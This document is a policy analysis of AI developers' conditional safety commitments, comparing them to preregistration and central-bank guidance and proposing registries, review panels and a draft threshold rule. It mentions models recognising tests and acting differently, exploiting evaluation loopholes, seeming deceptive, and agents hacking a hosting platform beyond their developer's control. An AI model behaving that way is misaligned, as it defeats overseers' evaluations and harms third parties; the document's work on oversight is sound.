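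Keeping a rule is stronger evidence that an organization is principled when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose a principled organization would keep such a rule with probability 0.8 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.1. Keeping it then raises the probability that the organization is principled from 50% to 89%. If the rule requires little sacrifice, and the probabilities are, say, 0.95 and 0.9, keeping it raises that probability only to 51%. The Bank of England's 7% rule apparently required little sacrifice.

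An organization can also repair some of the damage from an earlier breach by keeping a promise that requires a sacrifice. One that has fallen to 8% after making a change its commitment did not allow climbs back to 40% after keeping such a promise.

All the probabilities are invented, and real organizations don't divide neatly into two types. The calculation also treats each decision as independent evidence, although the same people and pressures may influence several of them. The 0.05 is the most questionable number because it depends on a principled organization being able to foresee nearly every good reason to change course. That is reasonable to expect of an experienced central bank, but less so of the first company to write a new kind of policy. If the figure were 0.3, a change without the stated condition would lower the chance that the organization is principled to 33% rather than 8%.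 Much of the quarrel over Anthropic's version 3.0 amounts to a disagreement about this number, since Karnofsky's defence implies that it is high and his critics' complaints imply that it is low.

*The effect of central bank credibility on forward guidance* (Cole and Martínez-García, 2023) uses professional economists' forecasts from 1981 to 2018 to estimate the Federal Reserve's credibility, defined as the weight people give to the belief that it will honour its guidance. The estimate was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even this modest shortfall from full credibility noticeably weakened the effect of guidance on output and inflation in the paper's model. The estimate relied on a prior assumption that credibility was probably high, but a more neutral assumption lowered it only slightly.

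A promise can also be believable when nobody trusts the organization making it, because an opportunist that can't break a promise is as reliable as a principled organization. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to overpower them. It could give them believable evidence of its intentions, or change its own options so that attacking them became unattractive or impossible. The Bayesian example deals only with intentions, but several of the differences between AI developers and the older fields concern what each is able to do.

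### Inferences and actions

Preregistration protects the inferences researchers draw from their data, whereas an if-then commitment is supposed to constrain what a developer does. A psychologist who departs from a preregistered plan can report both the planned analysis and the new one and let readers choose between them. A developer has no similar option, because it must either release a model or withhold it. If the model is dangerous, an honest explanation of why the company broke its commitment doesn't make the release safer.

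An if-then commitment, like a preregistered study, depends on an inference, because someone must first decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. A developer can set the tests and passing scores in advance, as a trial team does with its primary outcome. Preregistration can therefore help establish whether the condition has been met, but the promised action needs something closer to a clinical trial's stopping rule.

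Frameworks can also change how a company's own staff work, which neither comparison captures well. Anthropic hoped its policy would work as an "internal forcing function" by making staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and it credits the policy with better classifiers. A rule can have this effect even if outsiders doubt the company would keep it under pressure, but the effect gives regulators and the public little reason to rely on the rule.

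### Rivals

An AI developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and influence to a rival that doesn't, whereas no competing central bank takes over the pound if the Bank of England keeps interest rates too low.

Some frameworks allow for this by measuring risk against what other companies do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies' standards could fall together under such rules. For example, if two developers take turns releasing models and each accepts 10% more risk than the other's last release, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

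Scientists and drug companies also have rivals. A team that registered its outcomes while others did not would have found it harder to report an impressive result. Registration spread once the leading journals required it of everyone. Competition is therefore a good argument against expecting one company to accept a heavy burden alone, but a weaker argument against common rules. It is also a poor excuse for a developer to weaken its commitments silently, since disclosing the changes gives its rivals little advantage.

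### Who holds the evidence

Anyone could look up the British unemployment rate. AI developers choose most of their own tests, run them and decide which results to publish.

Drug companies also hold their own data, but they show it to regulators and often to an independent committee. AI has the beginnings of a similar arrangement. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR thought the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

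Such reviews depend on the developer's permission, and none of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges accountability by whether outsiders can see what an organization does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on this measure and AI developers' voluntary commitments as failing. These are one person's ratings, and METR's reviews provide more information and debate than Rost gives them credit for, but the consequences are still weak. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

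Better access would not remove all uncertainty. Rost notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium, whereas a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently. METR saw Anthropic's private data and still wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

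Science and central banking may have more to offer AI developers on who should judge a rule than on what it should measure. If a developer adopted the best practice of each of its peers, it would score 75% on risk governance, such as audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation today, while good measures of AI risk may not exist yet.

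### Few decisions and irreversible harm

In 2013 the Bank of England's committee met every month, so people could often see how it behaved. Suppose each decision was only 1.2 times as likely to come from a principled bank as from an opportunistic one. Twelve such decisions would raise the chance that the bank is principled from 50% to 90%, about as much as seeing it keep one difficult promise.

A developer may cross its most important threshold only once. *Conditional Recall* (2025), drawing on work by the economists Kreps and Wilson, notes that reputation works only if others can monitor behaviour accurately and those involved are patient. Redacted evidence makes monitoring less accurate, and a company that expects the next two years to decide the race has little reason to be patient.

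Developers often make smaller decisions, such as what to include in a risk report or whether to admit a missed test, and these build a record. But even an opportunist has a reason to keep easy promises until a hard one comes along, so a good record on small matters is limited evidence of how a developer will act on a large one.

Mistakes in AI may also be harder to undo. A central bank that keeps rates too low can raise them later, although people will already have suffered from inflation. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a catastrophe would leave no chance to improve the rule. This makes it more dangerous to learn by trial and error, as central banks did between 2012 and 2022. It also strengthens the case for rules that apply early, before anyone has proved the danger. Medicine is a useful guide because patients' deaths are irreversible too, which is partly why data monitoring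 committees look at interim results.

### Rules that nobody wrote in time

If nobody wrote a rule that would apply early, one proposed answer is a *retroactive if-then commitment*. Developers would imagine what a careful person would have written several years ago and act as though they had promised it. In 2020, for example, someone might have said that developers should pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since behaved in ways that at least resemble this. According to the proposal, developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. The rule would apply even if some of the evidence was ambiguous, because it would cover systems that look potentially dangerous as well as those that definitely are.

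Committing in advance helps protect against getting used to warning signs. Behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 can seem ordinary after several models have shown it and nothing terrible has happened.

But an imagined rule was not written down in advance. Someone who favours a pause will tend to imagine conditions that models have already met, while a developer will tend to imagine ones that are harder to meet. Preregistration is meant to prevent this kind of choice after the fact. People have also learned things since 2020, and some behaviour may have turned out to be less dangerous than they would have guessed.

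Rules that a company published and later abandoned are better evidence of what it once thought alarming than guesses about what it would have written. For example, in 2023 Anthropic published a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate autonomously, then loosened it a year later. The company could report which of its current models would have met the original threshold.

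## Practices that could carry over to AI developers

In 2024, Anthropic could loosen its threshold for self-copying models without being legally required to explain why. Today, a large developer that made such a change to the framework it publishes under California law would have to give its reasons. The law now serves part of the purpose that registries serve in medicine, and practices from science and central banking could cover some of what it leaves out.

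### What the law requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. SB 53 sets no capability threshold of its own and never requires a pause. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

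New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same framework duties. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

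The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It demands more than the American laws on one point. As METR quotes it, the code calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a signatory has to set a threshold before its model crosses it.

### Enforcement by late 2026

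The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the missing misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

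SB 53 did not cover that summer's most serious known incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The law counts an incident as critical if someone dies or is injured, if a catastrophic risk (on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) materializes, or, in some cases, if a model deceives its developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

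California sued OpenAI on November 16. The heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If the state wins, companies will have reason to treat any public statement about safety as enforceable, even one outside the framework that SB 53 requires.

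*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on September 1, a month after its enforcement powers began.

### Weakening a rule in the open

None of these laws stops a developer from weakening its own rule. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous abilities, and its new model scores 65%. The developer risks a penalty if it releases the model anyway, but it complies if it first raises the limit to 70% and explains that the old test was too sensitive. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public may learn of the new limit after the model is out. The law sets no standard for the justification and, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, doesn't define "material modification".

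A developer can also keep its strictest promises out of the document it publishes to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The pause commitment that Anthropic deleted in February 2026 was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, to which only the ban on misleading statements clearly applied. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked the compliance framework would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it requires so little.

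An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits every year from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but the final law does not require them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, defended this lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set good technical standards. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) add in *Trust but Verify* that the law will produce evidence for later policies, provided that California becomes better able to check what companies tell it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they make it more important to keep a clear record of what each company promised and when it changed those promises.

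### A registry and a table of changes

An outside registry would hold a dated copy of each rule before the developer needed it. The developer would fill in the seven parts, from indicator to disclosure, and attach its tests and passing scores. The registry would keep every version. If publishing a test question could help an attacker or let the question leak into training data, the developer could deposit a *hash*, a short code computed from the text, and reveal the text later. Anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the text had not changed.

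The closest thing AI has to a registry is Watchtower, where the Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies. But Watchtower can only record what companies publish, and nobody can turn away a developer that registers nothing, the way medical journals turned away unregistered trials. New York's new office might fill that role, since the amending bill lets it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. Medicine's record strongly supports using a registry to catch changes, because old versions of registry entries revealed switches that weren't visible in the latest ones. The evidence that registries prevent changes is weaker, since about a third of registered trials changed a primary outcome anyway.

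Beside each entry, the developer would keep a deviation table like the one Willroth and Atherton designed for psychologists, with an extra column showing whether each change weakened the rule. The table would also record what the developer knew about its test results when it made the change. Anthropic left this information out of its change log when it edited its security standard in May 2025, but the log and the company's duty to report noteworthy departures are otherwise a good start.

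The main obstacle is that, under SB 53, accurately reporting a deviation in the table could amount to admitting a violation, so a developer's lawyers will want to keep the table short. Lawmakers could address this by lowering penalties for deviations that a company reports promptly. The evidence that disclosure benefits those who do it is thin, because it comes mainly from a small survey of psychology editors. But the table takes so little work that a developer hardly needs better evidence to try it.

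### Approving the tests before training

A bigger change would be for developers to adopt the Registered Report format. Before starting a large training run, a developer would send outside reviewers its planned tests for dangerous abilities, the passing scores and the planned analysis. The plan would also have to specify how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's abilities, such as the tools they may use and the number of attempts, because a developer could otherwise pass by putting little effort into the tests. Once the reviewers approved the plan, the developer would train the model, run the tests and publish the results, whatever they were.

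OpenAI already sets some indicative scores in advance, although its own leaders judge what they mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers set thresholds in pairs, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. For example, if a model helps more than 10% of novices complete a laboratory task, its safeguards would have to block at least 99% of attempts to get that help. These numbers are invented, but the paper recommends that companies derive real ones from a stated limit on acceptable risk and leave a safety margin. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

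Researchers accept this kind of review because a journal promises to publish their results. A developer would also need something in return, perhaps a regulator's promise not to punish it for releasing a model that passed the approved tests. That promise would be risky if the tests were poor. Training can also take months, and by the end the tests may be too easy or the model may recognize them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The plan should therefore let testers add tests later, but count them only if they make the result more worrying.

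A plan would also need to define what counts as a new model. Google promises in its framework to run fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had run more safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode was already running on this new model. A rule requiring new evaluations after, say, a 15-point gain on any of several named tests would have avoided the argument.

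The best evidence for any of these practices is that psychology's Registered Reports have a much lower rate of positive results than ordinary papers, though bias in ordinary papers may explain only part of the gap. However, this evidence is about whether conclusions are honest, and a company with an honest test result can still release the model.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

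AI developers could leave that verdict to an independent committee, as drug companies do in clinical trials. Its members would see all the evidence, including unreleased models, and publish a finding. The developer could still make the final decision, as a drug company does, but it would have to publicly explain any disagreement with the committee.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest example, though METR could not make the determination and Anthropic controlled what was published. Most companies have little independent oversight even internally. Seven of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organizations exist to carry out broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

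Independence may be harder to arrange than access because AI companies hire many of the people who understand these systems. Ball advised on *Trust but Verify* before joining OpenAI, and one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic. Neither move implies bias, but a committee would need rules on its members' recent and future employment as well as their shareholdings.

Decades of use are a strong point in favour of data monitoring committees, but the aducanumab case shows that an independent committee can correctly apply a faulty rule, so outside judgement doesn't replace good tests. The question of who should write the standard also remains open. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed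 private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them.

### Escape clauses and forecasts

A useful escape clause names the condition, who decides whether it holds, and when the exemption ends. The Bank of England's knockouts named their conditions fairly well, and one of them gave the decision to a separate committee. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals adds a valuable requirement that the company announce when it uses the clause. Any AI developer would find such a clause difficult to apply, because it would need to know what a rival's unreleased models can do and how well the rival protects them.

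No case shows such an escape clause working under pressure. The support for including one is only moderate because it comes from rules that lacked a good one, especially the Federal Reserve's. AI developers can also avoid the clause more easily by rewriting the rule. To remove this temptation, a developer could promise to answer the same questions when it weakens a rule as when it uses the escape clause, such as whether a rival is careless and how much risk the change adds.

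A developer could warn people before a rule applies by publishing forecasts. Each quarter, it could estimate the chance that its models will cross a threshold by several dates, for example 20% by March and 60% by December, and keep the old estimates online. If a crossing happened after the developer had given it a 5% chance, outsiders would have some evidence that its judgement was poor. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap already contains dated goals with stated confidence, but they cover the safeguards it hopes to build and don't forecast when its models will become dangerous.

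Developers who object that forecasts reveal commercial plans could publish only the probability and give their reasons to an outside evaluator. The public may also take a date for a promise, as Australians did when their central bank gave 2024, so giving several dates, each with a probability, is safer than giving one. Central banks have had mixed results with their forecasts. The Bank of Canada moved its date as the outlook changed and avoided Australia's trouble, but the Bank of England's unemployment forecast was off by more than two years. That forecast was still useful because the public could see the mistake within months.

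### Review dates and inquiries

SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. If AI progress doubles in speed, a yearly review has to cover what used to be two years of progress. More frequent reviews would keep up, but each would give the company another opportunity to loosen the rule. To keep up without adding those opportunities, a developer could review the evidence every three months but change the rule only on fixed dates, with a delay before any weaker version takes effect. Kydland and Prescott recommended this sort of delay. None of the central-bank rules described here had a fixed review date, so they provide no direct evidence of how well one would work.

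After a developer used an escape clause, broke a rule or withdrew one, an outside inquiry would establish what the developer knew, what it considered and what it should change. The nearest voluntary example is Anthropic's review of its own first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it disclosed four lapses. California's lawsuit may produce a fuller account of events at OpenAI, but companies facing a lawsuit tend to share as little as they can. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. An inquiry would get more information if the company had agreed to the inquiry's terms beforehand and if the final report were meant to explain events rather than assign damages.

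Australia's experience provides reasonable support for holding inquiries. The Reserve Bank reviewed its yield target and forward guidance, described specifically what had gone wrong, and changed its approach. Nobody yet knows whether the new approach will work better in the next crisis.

### One estimate, two decisions

Many of these practices are ways of deciding in advance what to do with an uncertain number. In METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index, the company's estimated pace of improvement was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a rule had a threshold of 2, the estimate would fall below it, but the interval would extend above it.

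| Rule | Comparison | Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the best estimate reaches 2 | 1.9 is below 2 | No |
| Act unless 2 can be ruled out | 2.8 is above 2 | Yes |

Both rules sound sensible, so a developer that had written only "a threshold of 2" could choose either one after seeing the result.

The rules differ in how much they fear a missed crossing. If we treat the interval as a rough statement of probability, the first rule acts once the chance of having reached 2 is about 50%. The second acts once the chance is 2.5%, because that is the share above the top of a 95% interval. Acting makes sense when

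chance of a crossing × cost of missing it > cost of acting

so the first rule suits a developer that considers a missed crossing twice as costly as acting, and the second suits one that considers it 40 times as costly. For an estimate of 1.9 with this interval, the chance is roughly 40%, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Acting is then worthwhile if a miss would cost more than two and a half times as much as acting. Someone who thinks that runaway AI research could be catastrophic will easily accept that, at least for a modest action.

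### A draft rule

The draft below uses both rules, tying inexpensive precautions to the cautious rule and a delay in training to the other. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How fast the developer's best models, released or not, improve on a named index, divided by their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Before each quarter, the developer registers the benchmarks, the analysis code and the criteria for including models. |
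| Level | Stage 1: the top of the 95% interval is at least 2. Stage 2: the best estimate is at least 2. |
| Judge | Five outsiders with no financial interest in any AI developer see all the data and publish a finding within 14 days. The developer cannot overrule it. |
| Action | Stage 1: outside evaluators get each new model 30 days before the developer uses it for AI research. Stage 2: the developer also delays its next large training run until the panel finds that the registered safeguards work. |
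| Escape clause | The panel may lift the training delay for 90 days at a time if it finds that a rival has reached Stage 2 without similar safeguards. If the index stops being informative, Stage 1 applies until the panel approves a new one. |
| Review date | March 1 and September 1. A weaker version takes effect 90 days after publication, and never while a finding is due. |
| Duty to disclose deviations | The developer adds each departure to a public table within 14 days, with the reason and what it knew about the results at the time. |

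Under this rule, Stage 1 would probably have applied to Anthropic by August 2026. The company's central estimate was then just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's estimate of 1.9 would have kept Stage 1 in place that autumn without starting Stage 2. Anthropic announced a 14-day wait after it declared the threshold met in November, so the draft would have imposed a longer wait about three months sooner. The draft would not have required the delay to the next training run, which Anthropic chose for other reasons.

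The clause about an uninformative index addresses what Anthropic described as a "zone of ambiguity". When tests stop working, the precautions stay in place, which gives the developer a reason to build better tests.

### What caution costs

The cautious rule will raise many false alarms. If the interval stays as wide relative to the estimate, Stage 1 applies whenever the estimate is above about 1.36, since 1.36 × 2.8/1.9 ≈ 2. A developer whose true acceleration was only 1.4 would trigger it more than half the time. Checking every quarter makes a false alarm more likely, just as repeated looks at a clinical trial's data make a false positive more likely. With similar uncertainty, the other rule would miss a true acceleration of 2.2 more than a quarter of the time.

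Better measurement is of limited help. Ruling out 2 with an estimate of 1.9 would require the top of the interval to be within about 5% of the estimate, instead of 47% above it. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, narrowing the interval that much would take more than 50 times as much independent data. A developer close to the threshold will therefore almost always be in Stage 1.

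This is tolerable only if Stage 1 causes little disruption, and it would cause some. A company that finishes a model every two months would keep its newest model out of research for about half the time. Rivals without the rule would gain an advantage, and staff who had seen several false alarms might stop taking the next one seriously.

The rule also rewards gaming. Other reasonable analyses of the same index gave widely different figures, so a developer free to choose its analysis afterwards could often find one that ruled out 2. It could also shrink the interval by adding many nearly identical tests and treating them as independent. Preregistering the code and criteria prevents both, but it doesn't stop a developer from holding back a strong model until the quarter ends, or from training its models on useful research skills that the index doesn't measure. To catch either of these, the panel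 would need access to unfinished models and training plans.

If Stage 1 stayed on for a year or more, it would no longer serve as a warning. The developer should then make its precautions permanent and use the review to set a new first stage at a higher level.
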